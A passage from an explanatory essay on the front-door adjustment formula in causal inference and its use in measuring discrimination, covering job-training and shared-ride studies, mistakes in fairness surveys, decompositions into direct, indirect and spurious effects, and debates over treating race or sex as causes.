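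- back-door bias = (effect of U on Y) × [P(U=1|A=1) − P(U=1|A=0)];
- front-door bias = (effect of U on Y) × [P(U=1|A=1) − P(U=1|A=1,M=0)] − (direct effect of A on Y).

The back-door bias depends on how much people who signed up differ from people who did not, while the front-door bias depends on how much everyone who signed up differs from those who then dropped out. The direct effect, which is the effect of signing up on someone who never attends, enters the front-door bias with a minus sign because the dropouts' earnings already include it.

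An invented example shows how the back-door and front-door estimates can differ. Suppose that steady work habits (U=1) add $4,000 to a man's earnings, and that 50% of the men who sign up have them, compared with 40% of the dropouts and 80% of the eligible men who never sign up, many of whom already have good jobs. The back-door estimate is then too low by 4,000 × 0.3 = $1,200, and the front-door estimate is too high by 4,000 × 0.1 = $400. If signing up alone raised earnings by $100, perhaps because of advice given at registration, the front-door error would fall to $300.

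In the lecture slides *Front-Door Adjustment*, Fosse (2016) explains the training result differently, supposing that dropouts are more diligent and earn more than people who never signed up. That would make the back-door estimates too high. The estimates that adjust for earlier earnings were too high, but the others were too low, which means the men who signed up would have earned less than the controls even without the programme.

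The formulas also show that the imbalances depend on who drops out and why, so one good result does not carry over to other studies. In *Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models*, Thoemmes and Kim find that some violations of the conditions in linear models steadily increase the bias, while others produce several biases that can partly cancel.

### Subtracting the remaining bias

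Glynn and Kashin's 2017 article proposes a correction modelled on difference-in-differences, a standard method that uses a comparison where no effect is possible to measure bias. The training cannot have affected what the men earned before it began. Any difference in earlier earnings between future attendees and future dropouts must therefore come from the kind of people they are, and the analyst subtracts it:

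P(M=1|A=1) × (later difference in earnings − earlier difference in earnings).

This gave $1,345, slightly closer to the experimental result. The $30 change implies that attendees had earned only about $50 more than dropouts beforehand. The correction assumes that this difference would have stayed the same without the training. It fails if diligent men's earnings would have grown faster over the next 18 months anyway.

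Glynn and Kashin also tried a more cautious method, using men who had never married to measure the bias. The programme probably helped these men too, though less than it helped married men, so subtracting the difference found among them removes too much and gives a lower bound for married men. The uncorrected estimate is an upper bound if diligence pushes it upwards. The experimental result lay between the two bounds for all 12 sets of characteristics.

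In the same article, Glynn and Kashin applied the method to early voting in Florida, with much less success. They tested whether the option of voting in person before election day raised turnout in 2008 among people who had used it in 2006. The mediator was voting early in 2008, and the plain front-door estimates were implausibly large, almost inevitably, because everyone who votes early has by definition voted. After subtracting the corresponding estimates for people who had voted by absentee ballot or on election day in 2006, they found small positive effects. But they acknowledged that early voting also shortens the queues on election day, which can affect turnout without going through the mediator, and they had no experiment to compare with.

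### Shared rides in Chicago

The training estimate was biased because trainees decide for themselves whether to attend. *The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2021) uses a mediator that people control much less. Uber and Lyft passengers can agree to share a car with a stranger in return for a lower fare. Drivers believe that sharing leads to lower tips, but thrifty people may both choose the cheaper ride and tip little, whatever happens in the car. Here A is agreeing to share, M is actually sharing, Y is the tip, and thrift is the unrecorded confounder. A passenger who agrees to share ends up sharing only if the app finds another willing passenger going the same way at the same time.

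The City of Chicago publishes records of these rides. The analysis covers 95.7 million from 2019.

| | Rides | Share of passengers who tipped |
|---|---|---|
| Did not agree to share | 77.0 million | 20.4% |
| Agreed and shared | 13.1 million | 8.6% |
| Agreed but rode alone | 5.6 million | 9.2% |

In the table, 70% of the passengers who agreed to share got a match, and they tipped 0.6 percentage points less often than the ones who rode alone. A rough front-door estimate of the effect of agreeing is therefore 0.7 × (−0.6), or about −0.4 points. The raw gap between passengers who agreed and those who did not is −11.7 points.

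The match is only partly due to chance. When a baseball game ends, for example, many people want cars at once, which affects the odds of a match and perhaps the tips. Bellemare and colleagues therefore compare rides between the same two districts in the same two-hour slot of the same day, and adjust for the fare. They then repeat the analysis with fewer adjustments. The estimates below are changes in the chance of a tip, in percentage points.

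| Adjusted for | Ordinary comparison | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| Fare, place and time | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| Place and time | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| Fare | −9.8 | −0.6 |
| Nothing | −11.7 | −0.4 |

The front-door estimate stays small throughout, while the ordinary comparison shrinks towards it as the adjustments remove more of the differences between passengers. One would expect this if thrift explains most of the gap. The results for tip size and for the tip as a share of the fare show the same pattern, with front-door estimates roughly a tenth and an eighth of the ordinary ones, respectively.

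The main estimate splits much as the bank's raw gap did:

−6.3 = −0.8 − 5.5.

The 5.5 points are the difference in tipping between passengers who agreed to share a ride and those who did not, holding fixed whether the ride was actually shared. If agreeing affects tipping only through actual sharing, the whole difference is due to confounding, like the bank's 18 points.

The fare weakens the case for full mediation, because a passenger who agrees to share pays less even if no match is found, and people often tip a percentage of what they pay. Bellemare and colleagues reply that the fare is a cause of the choice, since passengers see both prices before choosing, and that they adjust for it. But the choice also affects the price a passenger pays. The estimate is best read as the effect of agreeing to share at a given fare, excluding any effect of the discount.

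They also predict that a trial that randomly assigned passengers to the two services would give similar results, but nobody has reported such a trial.

### The complaint that credible applications are missing

Economists have mostly ignored front-door adjustment, and Bellemare and colleagues say this is because it is hard to find a case where its conditions credibly hold. They cite Imbens's *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, which criticised the smoking example, as a statement of this view. Bellemare and Bloem (2020), a draft from before the shared-ride study, illustrates this difficulty, since it had no observational application and relied on simulated data and two experiments.

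In one of those experiments, researchers gave rice farmers in Mali a full dose of free fertiliser, half a dose or none. The later draft treats receiving any free fertiliser as A and the dose as M. It reports a front-door estimate that free fertiliser raises the share of farmers using fertiliser by 60 percentage points, against 64 in the ordinary analysis of the experiment. This is weak evidence for the method, because the fertiliser was assigned at random, so there was no confounding to remove, and because the 60 points come from a version that leaves A out of the second regression. With A included, as the front-door formula requires, the estimate is 1 point.

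That failure is another case of missing positivity. With A held fixed, the regression can estimate the effect of the dose only by comparing farmers who got a full dose with farmers who got half. Nearly all farmers in both groups use fertiliser, so the dose appears to make no difference, and the regression wrongly applies that result to the step from no fertiliser to some.

Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler used data on shared rides to answer the sceptics. Their 2021 draft calls the study the first application to observational data in which the conditions for a single estimate plausibly hold. The final version (2024) drops the word "first" from the abstract but says that the conditions do hold. The draft presented the estimate as an average effect for all passengers, while the final version describes it as the effect on those who agree to share, because nobody shares a ride without agreeing to.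 As of January 2024, they knew of only two other published applications in the social sciences, both by Glynn and Kashin, who had written that the conditions do not hold for job training.

The job training study has an experiment to compare with, but the front-door conditions fail there; they are more plausible in the shared-ride study, which has no experiment. A sceptic can accept both results and still doubt that researchers will often find mediators of this kind.

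Bellemare and colleagues also simulated cases where the method's conditions fail. In one simulation, the true effect was 0.25, and the ordinary comparison gave 0.45 even when the confounder did not directly affect the mediator. They then added a direct influence of the confounder on the mediator. Front-door adjustment was more accurate than the ordinary comparison while this influence was weak. The two were about equally wrong when it was twice as strong as the confounder's influence on the mediator through the treatment, and beyond that point front-door adjustment was worse. In another simulation, the treatment worked through two mediators, but the analyst recorded only one. The true effect was 0.50, the ordinary comparison gave 0.70, and front-door adjustment gave 0.25, the part of the effect that passed through the recorded mediator.

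### What race and age lack

In both main studies, the treatment is a small administrative act. Signing up for a course can hardly raise a man's earnings if he never attends, and agreeing to share a car matters little to a passenger who rides alone, apart from the discount. Race and age, however, can affect a decision in many ways, because they shape schooling, work and housing, and an interviewer can usually see them. A single recorded mediator such as credit history is unlikely to account for all of these, and the simulation with two mediators shows how much of an effect the estimate can miss.

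Chance also played a large part in which passengers got a match. It plays no comparable part in who builds up a long credit history or gets a degree. These develop over years, under the influence of family, health and temperament, which may also affect the lender's or employer's decision. The app also looks for a match soon after the passenger agrees to share, so few other causes can intervene, whereas race has had decades to affect things that influence both the mediator and the outcome.

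Bellemare and colleagues suggest looking for cases in which people choose the treatment but something outside their control determines the mediator. One of their examples, which they credit to another economist, resembles a discrimination problem. A criminal record affects employment through a background check, which can miss a real record or report one that does not exist. If these mistakes are random, employers will sometimes be told different things about similar applicants. For age, the equivalent would be a wrong date of birth in a file. This works only if the employer has no other source of information about age, and an interviewer can usually judge it without the file.

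The correction for dropouts is also mostly unusable for sensitive attributes, because it needs a period before the treatment or a group that the treatment cannot affect. People who convert to a religion or become disabled as adults have such a period, but there is none for race. Researchers cannot randomly assign race to obtain a benchmark either, and experiments that vary the names on résumés provide a benchmark only for the effect of the race an employer perceives.

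## How the formula entered the measurement of discrimination, 2020 to 2024

The front-door criterion reached the study of discrimination through surveys of fair machine learning, which tries to detect and prevent unequal treatment by programs that learn from data. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) examine nineteen causal definitions of fairness and ask which ones an analyst can calculate from records.

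Their opening example is an imaginary program that fires teachers and is suspected of punishing those given weak classes. It fires 5.8% of the teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones, so the raw gap is zero. But weak classes are mostly in poor neighbourhoods, where the program hardly fires anyone. In rich neighbourhoods it fires 25% of the teachers with weak classes and 7% of the others. Back-door adjustment for neighbourhood gives firing rates of 13% for teachers with weak classes and 4.4% for those with strong ones.

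This works only if the neighbourhood is recorded. In their 2022 survey of identification results, Makhlouf and colleagues remove it from the data and construct two models that fit the remaining data almost equally well. If every class were weak, the program would fire 13.5% of teachers under one model and 12.5% under the other. *A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* also lists unidentifiable effects among the field's main challenges.

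Both surveys suggest front-door adjustment when A and Y share an unobserved cause. *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge* (2023) points out that discrimination data usually contain many variables that come after the sensitive attribute and can affect the outcome, whereas most causal studies rely on variables from before the treatment. Discrimination data therefore suit the method in one respect, since they offer many candidates for M. But the method would not work in the teacher example, where the program takes the level of the class as an input, so A affects Y directly and full mediation fails.

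### What the surveys say the criterion is

The 2020 survey requires that there be no back-door paths from A to the mediator and that A block all back-door paths from the mediator to Y. It does not mention full mediation, so a diagram can meet both conditions and still have a direct arrow A → Y alongside an unrecorded common cause of A and Y. The survey correctly gives that combination as the simplest case in which the effect of A on Y is not identifiable. Adding a mediator to the diagram does not make it identifiable.

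The shorter list would also allow different figures for the same total effect. Suppose birthplace affects loan approval through credit history and, separately, through job security. Each mediator meets the two back-door conditions by itself, so an auditor who used credit history would get a different figure from one who used job security.

The printed formula has a separate fault. In the notation used here, it is

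P(y|do(a)) = Σ_m P(y|m,a) P(a) P(m|a),

with P(a) where the sum over a′ belongs. Since P(a) does not depend on m, it comes out of the sum, and what remains is P(y|a). The whole expression is therefore P(y,a), the share of all applicants who belong to group a and have outcome y. In the lending example this is 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27 for the foreign-born and 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 for the native-born, a difference of −0.01, where the correct formula gives −0.20. The result depends mostly on the sizes of the groups. If only a fifth of the applicants were foreign-born and the approval rates stayed the same, the difference would be 0.108 − 0.448 = −0.34.

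This is almost certainly a slip in copying. The line before it in the survey, Σ_m P(y|do(m)) P(m|do(a)), is correct, although it holds only under the full mediation that the list of conditions leaves out. The survey also derives a more general formula, for a diagram with a recorded covariate W, and there the sum over a′ is in place:

P(y|do(a)) = Σ_w P(w) Σ_m P(m|a,w) Σ_a′ P(y|m,a′,w) P(a′|w).

If there is no W, this becomes the ordinary front-door formula. If W is the applicant's age, for example, the auditor does the front-door calculation within each age group and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of all applicants. Age can then influence birthplace, credit history and approval without biasing the estimate, because it is recorded.

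The identification survey by Makhlouf and colleagues, which appeared in March 2022, corrects both points by listing all three conditions and printing the sum over a′. It describes full mediation as all "direct paths" from A to Y passing through M, but evidently means directed paths, since a direct path in the sense of the single arrow A → Y cannot pass through M. A conference version by Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, *Identifiability of Causal-based ML Fairness Notions*, followed at the end of 2022. The June 2022 revision of the 2020 survey still has two conditions and P(a).

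These mistakes matter because readers who turn to such surveys for guidance are unlikely to derive the formula again before using it. *When causality meets fairness* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2024), the journal version of the 2020 survey, offers a guideline for choosing a fairness notion that suits a real-world case. The wrong P(a) is easy to detect because the values for approval and refusal add up to P(a) instead of 1, but no such check reveals a missing condition.

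### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Front-door adjustment measures the total effect, one of several causal quantities that researchers have proposed as measures of discrimination. In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim divided the raw gap into three parts. For the bank, with native-born applicants as the reference group, the three parts are as follows.

- The direct effect is the change in approval if applicants had been born abroad but had kept the credit histories they would have had as natives.
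- The indirect effect, or effect through the mediator, is the change if they had been born in the country but had the credit histories they would have had as immigrants.
- The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the two groups of applicants if everyone had been born in the country.

In the lending example, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20. If the foreign-born applicants had been born in the country, the bank would have approved 74% of them, because so many come from wealthy families. It approves 56% of native-born applicants, so the spurious effect is 0.74 − 0.56 = +0.18. The total effect includes the direct and indirect effects but not the spurious effect.

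Makhlouf and colleagues rank the total effect as easier to obtain than its two components, the direct and indirect effects. In principle, an experiment that assigned A at random could measure the total effect. The direct and indirect effects concern a person who is foreign-born along one path and native-born along another, and nobody can be observed in that state. When there are unrecorded confounders, even experiments are not generally enough to identify these components.

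Measuring only the total effect can hide discrimination, because effects in opposite directions can cancel. Binkyte and colleagues simulate an employer who hires 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives. The total effect of being liberal is still slightly positive, at +2.7 percentage points, because the raw gap comes largely from liberals' lower socioeconomic status, which is a confounder in the simulation. The direct effect is −11.7 points, but liberals do more community service, which the employer rewards, and this indirect effect of +13.5 points outweighs the direct penalty. Home address contributes another +2.7 points. (The parts do not add up exactly to the total because the simulated model is not linear.) An auditor who knew only the total effect would report that the employer treats liberals slightly better, and would miss the direct penalty.

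The total effect also combines paths that people judge differently. In an example from the 2020 survey, sex influences an applicant's education and hobbies, and the employer considers both. Makhlouf and colleagues call education an explaining variable, meaning that the employer can justify using it. They call a mechanical hobby a proxy because it has no bearing on the job and mainly indicates the applicant's sex. Binkyte and colleagues likewise treat community service as an explaining variable and home address as a proxy. They add that when a path runs through several mediators, one explaining variable is enough to make the effect along that path acceptable.

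When front-door adjustment uses a single mediator M, full mediation means the total effect runs entirely through M. The classification of M therefore determines whether the whole effect counts as discrimination in this sense. All of the bank's 20 points count if credit history is a proxy, and none do if it is an explaining variable. The formula gives the size of the effect, but the auditor needs a separate argument for how to classify credit history.

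### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The law instead distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Courts in the United States and the European Union have applied both doctrines to many cases, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2022) builds on them. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A claimant can prove it by showing that someone in a similar situation, but outside the protected group, would have fared better. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The defendant may answer that the practice is a business necessity, for instance because it measures something relevant to the job.

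Plecko and Bareinboim translate the doctrines into a range of causal requirements. The weakest, which corresponds to disparate treatment, is that A have no direct effect on Y. The strictest is that A have no effect on Y at all. Business necessity determines where a case falls between the two. Makhlouf and colleagues instead put the total effect under disparate impact, and direct, indirect and path-specific effects under disparate treatment. An effect through a proxy is therefore disparate treatment in their scheme but disparate impact in Plecko and Bareinboim's.

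Under either arrangement, a front-door estimate is relevant to disparate impact. In the bank example, it would show that birthplace puts the foreign-born at a 20-point disadvantage through a neutral-looking requirement. The bank would reply that credit history predicts repayment, and the case would depend on whether that is true. The estimate gives no evidence about disparate treatment, because the method assumes no direct effect.

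### Whether the spurious part counts

Researchers disagree about whether a measure of discrimination should leave out the spurious effect, as the total effect does. Binkyte and colleagues think it should. They regard the spurious effect as a product of how the data arose or were collected, and they rely on the legal but-for test, which is whether the decision would have been different but for the protected characteristic. Changing an applicant's birthplace would not change the family's wealth, so whatever wealth contributes to the gap fails the test.

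By contrast, *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) counts the indirect and spurious effects together as indirect discrimination, on the ground that a factor related to the sensitive attribute can serve as a proxy for it. The doctrine of disparate impact seems to support this, because it concerns whether a neutral practice burdens a group, and a practice can do so even if membership of the group did not cause the trait that the practice rewards.

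Suppose the distribution of family wealth were reversed, so that 20% of the foreign-born and 80% of the native-born came from wealthy families. The bank would then approve 36% of the foreign-born and 74% of the native-born. Of this 38-point gap, 20 points come from credit history and 18 from the officers' preference for wealthy families. The total effect is still −0.20. An auditor who reported only the total effect would miss the 18 points, even though they result from a preference that the bank could abandon and would find hard to defend.

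A gap by itself does not prove disparate impact either. In the conference tutorial *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Bareinboim and Plecko (2022) quote the rule that the claimant must also identify a policy of the defendant. This rule excludes gaps that no policy of the defendant brings about, but it does not exclude every spurious effect. The bank's preference for wealthy families, for example, is a policy even though its effect on the gap is spurious in the technical sense.

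The line between an effect and a spurious association can also depend on how the diagram is drawn. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives zip code as an example of a confounder, whereas home address is a mediator in the hiring simulation. Both are defensible, since people are born into a neighbourhood and later choose, or have to accept, another. Binkyte and colleagues discuss *Cook v. HSBC*, a case about a credit-scoring system that considered where applicants lived and so favoured mostly white neighbourhoods. The harm from such a system is part of the total effect of race if residence is a mediator, but is spurious and excluded from the total effect if residence is a confounder.

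The but-for question and the question about burdensome practices are both reasonable but can have different answers. Front-door adjustment is designed for the but-for question. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending rule burdens the foreign-born should not subtract the part of the gap that runs through family wealth.

### Full mediation assumes there is no direct discrimination

Most suspicions of discrimination concern the direct effect. Binkyte and colleagues consider it always discriminatory and unjustifiable, and Plecko and Bareinboim treat its absence as the minimum requirement for fairness. Front-door adjustment requires full mediation, which means that the direct effect is zero. An auditor who uses it to test whether loan officers discriminate has therefore already assumed that they do not discriminate directly.

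Let the officers now dislike applicants born abroad and lower their chance of approval by 10 points, whatever their credit history and family:

P(Y=1|M,A,U) = 0.15 + 0.5M + 0.3U − 0.10A.

If everyone had been born abroad, the approval rate would be 35%, and if everyone had been born in the country, it would be 65%, so the total effect is −30 percentage points. The raw approval rates are 44% for people born abroad and 56% for people born in the country, a gap of −12 percentage points.

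The front-door formula still returns −0.20. Approval rates for the foreign-born are now 79% with a long credit history and 29% with a short one, while those for the native-born remain 71% and 21%. The inner sums are 0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.25. Both have fallen by 5 points, so their difference is still 0.50, and −0.4 × 0.50 = −0.20. The formula would also return −0.20 for a direct effect of any other size, as long as it is the same for every applicant born abroad.

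| Direct effect | Raw gap | True total effect | Front-door formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| 0 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.35 | −0.20 |

The figure of −0.20 is correct as the effect through credit history. It is wrong as the total effect in every row except the one without a direct effect. The raw gap does respond to the officers' hostility, but a front-door analysis puts the response down to confounding. With a penalty of 10 points, the gap splits into

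−0.12 = −0.20 + 0.08,

and the analyst attributes the 8 points to unrecorded differences between the groups. In fact they are the 18 points from family wealth minus the 10 points of hostility.

A penalty that varies between applicants can even move the front-door estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the officers distrust only those foreign-born applicants who have a long credit history, and lower their chances by 10 percentage points. If everyone had been born abroad, 30% of the population would incur the penalty, so the true total effect goes from −0.20 to −0.23. The front-door estimate goes from −0.20 to −0.18, which suggests less discrimination even though the bank has started to discriminate directly.

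No one can detect the mistake from the files, because a bank with indifferent officers and a different distribution of family wealth could have the same approval rates.

Most causal research on fairness allows a direct arrow from the sensitive attribute A to the outcome Y but assumes no hidden confounding, whereas a front-door diagram allows a hidden common cause of A and Y but forbids the direct arrow. The Standard Fairness Model, the template diagram in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, takes the first approach. It sorts the recorded variables into the sensitive attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome, and in its basic form it assumes that no hidden confounding connects these groups. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* keeps the direct arrow and allows hidden causes that A shares with the outcome, the mediators and the recorded confounders. These assumptions are more realistic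 than either of the others, but they are too weak for any formula to give a unique value for the total effect.

An error of this kind can reverse the conclusion of an audit. Binkyte and colleagues propose judging a decision program by comparing the total effect of A on its decisions with the total effect of A on the human decisions that preceded them. The program amplifies the disparity if the effect on its decisions is larger in the same direction, and mitigates it if that effect is smaller. They have in mind cases where a court asks whether the outcome would have been different without the program. Suppose a program replaces the hostile loan officers, and the total effect of A is −0.25 on its decisions and was −0.30 on theirs. The program has mitigated the disparity. An auditor who used the front-door formula to estimate the effect on the officers' decisions would get −0.20 and wrongly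 conclude that the program had amplified the disparity.

### When the decision-maker cannot see the attribute

Full mediation is most plausible when the decision-maker sees neither A nor any trace of it outside M. Removing birthplace from the application form is not enough, because the decision-maker may still respond to an accent, a foreign school or a gap in employment at the time of migration. M must include any of these that influence the decision.

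A program that does not have A among its inputs meets the requirement more easily, provided that the auditor knows all the other inputs and includes in M those that A affects. Such a program can still be unfair. Binkyte and colleagues train several on their simulated hiring data. Leaving out the attribute removes the direct effect, but in a program that relies mainly on home address, the total effect for liberals is a disadvantage of 8.4 points, compared with an advantage of 2.7 points in the human decisions.

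There is usually little need for front-door adjustment with such a program. The method's advantage over simpler ones is that it works even when a cause of the decision is unrecorded, and a program whose inputs are all on record has no such cause. The method is most useful when a person decides from a file that conceals A but contains information the auditor will never see. Suppose a committee at the bank's head office, which never meets the applicants, receives each applicant's credit history and a confidential letter about the family's finances. The bank removes names and birthplaces before the committee sees the files and destroys the letters after it decides. Family wealth remains an unrecorded confounder, but birthplace can affect the decision only through credit history, provided the letters contain no sign of it.

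Even this arrangement does not exclude discrimination in the ordinary sense, because the committee can guess. In the lending example, 80% of the applicants from wealthy families were born abroad. A committee hostile to immigrants could therefore turn down the applicants with wealthy families. Let wealth lower the chance of approval by 30 points instead of raising it:

P(Y=1|M,U) = 0.45 + 0.5M − 0.3U.

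The raw gap is now −0.38. Full mediation still holds because a different birthplace would not have changed the family's wealth or the letter. The front-door formula correctly gives a total effect of −0.20. People who set out to reject immigrants produced the other 18 points, which count as spurious in the causal classification.

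## What the formula measures when the attribute also acts directly

When the loan officers cut every foreign-born applicant's chance of approval by 10 percentage points, the total effect of birthplace was −0.30, but the front-door formula still returned −0.20, the part that runs through credit history. Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017) proved more generally in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects* that the formula measures the effect through the mediator even when A also affects Y directly and the two share an unrecorded cause.

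The result needs a notation for things that did not happen. Let M(a) be the credit history a person would have had with A=a, and let Y(a,m) be the decision the bank would have made if the person had A=a and M=m. The formula then gives

E[Y(A,M(a))] = Σ_m P(m|a) Σ_a′ E[Y|m,a′] P(a′).

E[Y(A,M(a))] is the average outcome if each person kept their own A but had the M they would have had under A=a. Here A is the applicant's real birthplace, which the officers still react to. If they do not react to it at all, E[Y(A,M(a))] equals the average outcome under do(A=a), so Pearl's result is the special case with full mediation.

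The hostile officers approve 79% of foreign-born applicants with long credit histories and 29% of those with short ones. They approve 71% of native-born applicants with long histories and 21% of those with short ones. Applying these rates to different mixes of long and short histories gives the following approvals.

| Mix of credit histories | Born abroad | Born in the country | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
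| As recorded | 44% | 56% | 50% |
| Everyone has the mix of the native-born | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| Everyone has the mix of the foreign-born | 44% | 36% | 40% |

The formula returns the lower two figures in the last column, and their difference, 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, is the effect through credit history. Fulcher and colleagues prefer a comparison with the actual average outcome, E[Y] − E[Y(A,M(0))], and call it the population intervention indirect effect. For the bank it is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. Unequal credit histories lower the average outcome across all applicants by 10 points, because the foreign-born, who are half of the applicants, lose 20 points.

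The direct effect remains out of reach, because the same files would also fit a bank with indifferent officers and fewer wealthy immigrants.

The formula therefore misses what many people mean by bias. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as an unjustified direct effect, and a disparity as an effect along a path that includes at least one bias. In their example, *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an employer required a high-school diploma that the business did not need. They see this as a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity in hiring.

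### Why the hidden cause drops out

The proof uses four conditions, which Fulcher and colleagues state for people with the same recorded covariates:

- a person's recorded M and Y are the ones that go with the A and M the person really has (consistency);
- M(a) is independent of A, so no unrecorded cause links birthplace and credit history;
- among people with A=a′, Y(a′,m) is independent of M(a), for every a, a′ and m;
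- every combination of A and M occurs (positivity).

Leaving out covariates, the derivation begins by splitting the average by the group people belong to and by the M they would have had under a:

E[Y(A,M(a))] = Σ_a′ P(a′) Σ_m P(M(a)=m|A=a′) E[Y(a′,m)|M(a)=m,A=a′].

The conditions then replace each unobservable term with one that the auditor can calculate.

| Equality | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| P(M(a)=m∣A=a′) = P(m∣a) | M(a) is independent of A, and people with A=a show their M(a) |
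| E[Y(a′,m)∣M(a)=m,A=a′] = E[Y(a′,m)∣A=a′] | Third condition |
| E[Y(a′,m)∣A=a′] = E[Y∣m,a′] | Third condition with a=a′, then consistency |

Substituting these terms gives the front-door formula. The derivation keeps each group's family wealth and treatment by the officers as they are, and the group's approval rates already reflect both. It therefore doesn't require knowing how the bank would have treated a foreign-born applicant if that applicant had been native-born.

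The usual indirect effect, by contrast, compares credit histories while fixing A at one value for everyone, so it again depends on hidden wealth. Suppose the files show that a long history adds 30 points for the foreign-born and 45 for the native-born. There are two possible explanations. Officers may give less credit for a long history when the applicant is foreign-born, or birthplace may be irrelevant and a long history may add 25 points for applicants from wealthy families and 50 for the rest. If everyone keeps their own birthplace, the effect is −0.4 × 37.5 points, or −0.15, under both explanations. If everyone is treated as foreign-born, it is −0.12 under the first and −0.15 under the second, and the files cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. Fulcher and colleagues show separately that the usual indirect effect can still be measured when the hidden confounder does not alter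 how much the mediator adds.

This also explains the front-door estimate of −0.18 for officers who distrusted only foreign-born applicants with long credit histories. That estimate was wrong as a total effect, but it correctly measures the effect through credit history, because a long history helps foreign-born applicants less at such a bank.

### An assumption across two worlds

The third condition, the difficult one, concerns both an applicant's chance of approval as a foreign-born person with a given history and the history the same applicant would have had as a native. No experiment could show both, because one person cannot be both foreign-born and native. Statisticians call such an assumption cross-world. Fulcher and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is cross-world, and that under full mediation it reduces to one that is not.

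Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding*, conclude that the result does not truly generalize Pearl's, because it drops full mediation but adds an untestable cross-world assumption that Pearl's version does not need. They are right about the logic, but an auditor may still find the exchange worthwhile. Full mediation is plainly false for most attributes, while the cross-world assumption follows from the diagram if the unrecorded influences on each variable are independent of one another.

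The condition fails in one common situation, where birthplace affects an applicant's job and the job affects both credit history and approval. E[Y(A,M(a))] then depends on both the job the applicant has, which influences the decision directly, and the job the applicant would have had under A=a, which influences M(a). Recording the job does not help, because the files contain only the job the applicant has. The auditor can instead include the job in M and measure the effect through job and credit history together.

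### Savings advice in Zanzibar

Fulcher and colleagues applied their result to Safer Deliveries, a programme in Zanzibar that encouraged women to give birth in a health facility. Community health workers visited pregnant women and used a mobile app that sorted each woman into a risk category and recommended an amount to save for the birth. The app usually recommended more to high-risk women because it sent them to one of only four referral hospitals. A is whether the woman was in the high-risk category, M is the recommended amount and Y is what her family had saved by delivery.

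Poverty and attitudes to health care, about which the programme had recorded little, could affect both a woman's risk and her savings. Full mediation is also doubtful, since a family that learns of a high risk may save more whatever the app recommends. But the app calculated the recommendation (M) from the risk category and the distance to a suitable facility, so hidden causes of M were less likely. The analysis adjusted for district, but that may not be quite enough, because distance also varies within a district and families far from a hospital may save more for transport.

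The data covered 4,102 women, 738 of them at high risk, and average savings were $14.09. The analysis estimated how much lower the average would have been if every woman had received the recommendation for low or medium risk.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models of both recommended and actual savings | $0.22 | $0.15 to $0.30 |
| Model of recommended savings only | $0.02 | −$0.20 to $0.23 |
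| Doubly robust | $0.14 | −$0.03 to $0.32 |

The doubly robust method can still be valid when some of its statistical models are wrong, and its interval includes zero. Fulcher and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the recommendations affected savings, after tests found no significant difference between the doubly robust estimate and the others. That is weak support, because estimates this imprecise could differ considerably without the difference being significant. The effect would also be small. Only high-risk women would have received a different recommendation, so an average of $0.14 across all women means about $0.80 per high-risk woman.

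### Whether race or sex can be a cause

Fulcher and colleagues dropped the assumption of full mediation but kept M(a), the value a person's mediator would have had if their attribute were different. Some critics say M(a) is meaningless when the attribute is race or sex. Traag and Waltman trace one objection to the statistician Paul Holland, whose slogan was "no causation without manipulation".

In 2018 Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, raised another difficulty, which is that even someone willing to imagine a man as a woman has to decide what else changes. Traag and Waltman ask whether the clothes, hair and jewellery should change too, since people might react differently to a man in women's clothing than to a man in men's clothing.

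Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu extended the argument in a 2020 paper, which holds that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. At Berkeley, women applied to different departments from men. If that pattern is part of what being a woman means in a society, then the arrow from sex to department is a mistake, because a thing does not cause its own parts. Front-door adjustment would then be wrong to treat P(m|a) as the effect of A on M. The version without full mediation would also have a problem, because it changes M while holding A fixed, and changing M would change part of A.

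Traag and Waltman reply that people constantly reason about race and gender as causes, and that defining bias without causation only obscures the matter. Like Pearl, they do not require that anyone be able to change the attribute. They admit that they have no definitive answer about what else should change with it, but point out that this question also arises for other kinds of causes. Researchers who ask whether interdisciplinary papers get fewer citations must also decide whether a paper's topic and writing style would change along with its interdisciplinarity.

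This is a fair defence of causal language, but a front-door analyst also has to list what belongs to A and what belongs to M, and the list affects the answer. If an accent is part of being foreign-born, the officers' reaction to it is a direct effect. If the accent is a separate consequence of birthplace, it is another mediator. The list is fairly short for birthplace, but people disagree about nearly every item on the list for race.

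### Changing what a decision-maker believes

Another reply is to replace the attribute with someone's perception of it, as Pearl did in 1995 when he proposed studying the employer's awareness of a person's sex. Wen and colleagues use this idea to reinterpret the formula. They call the perception an intervening variable, meaning that it follows from A, comes before Y and could in principle be changed.

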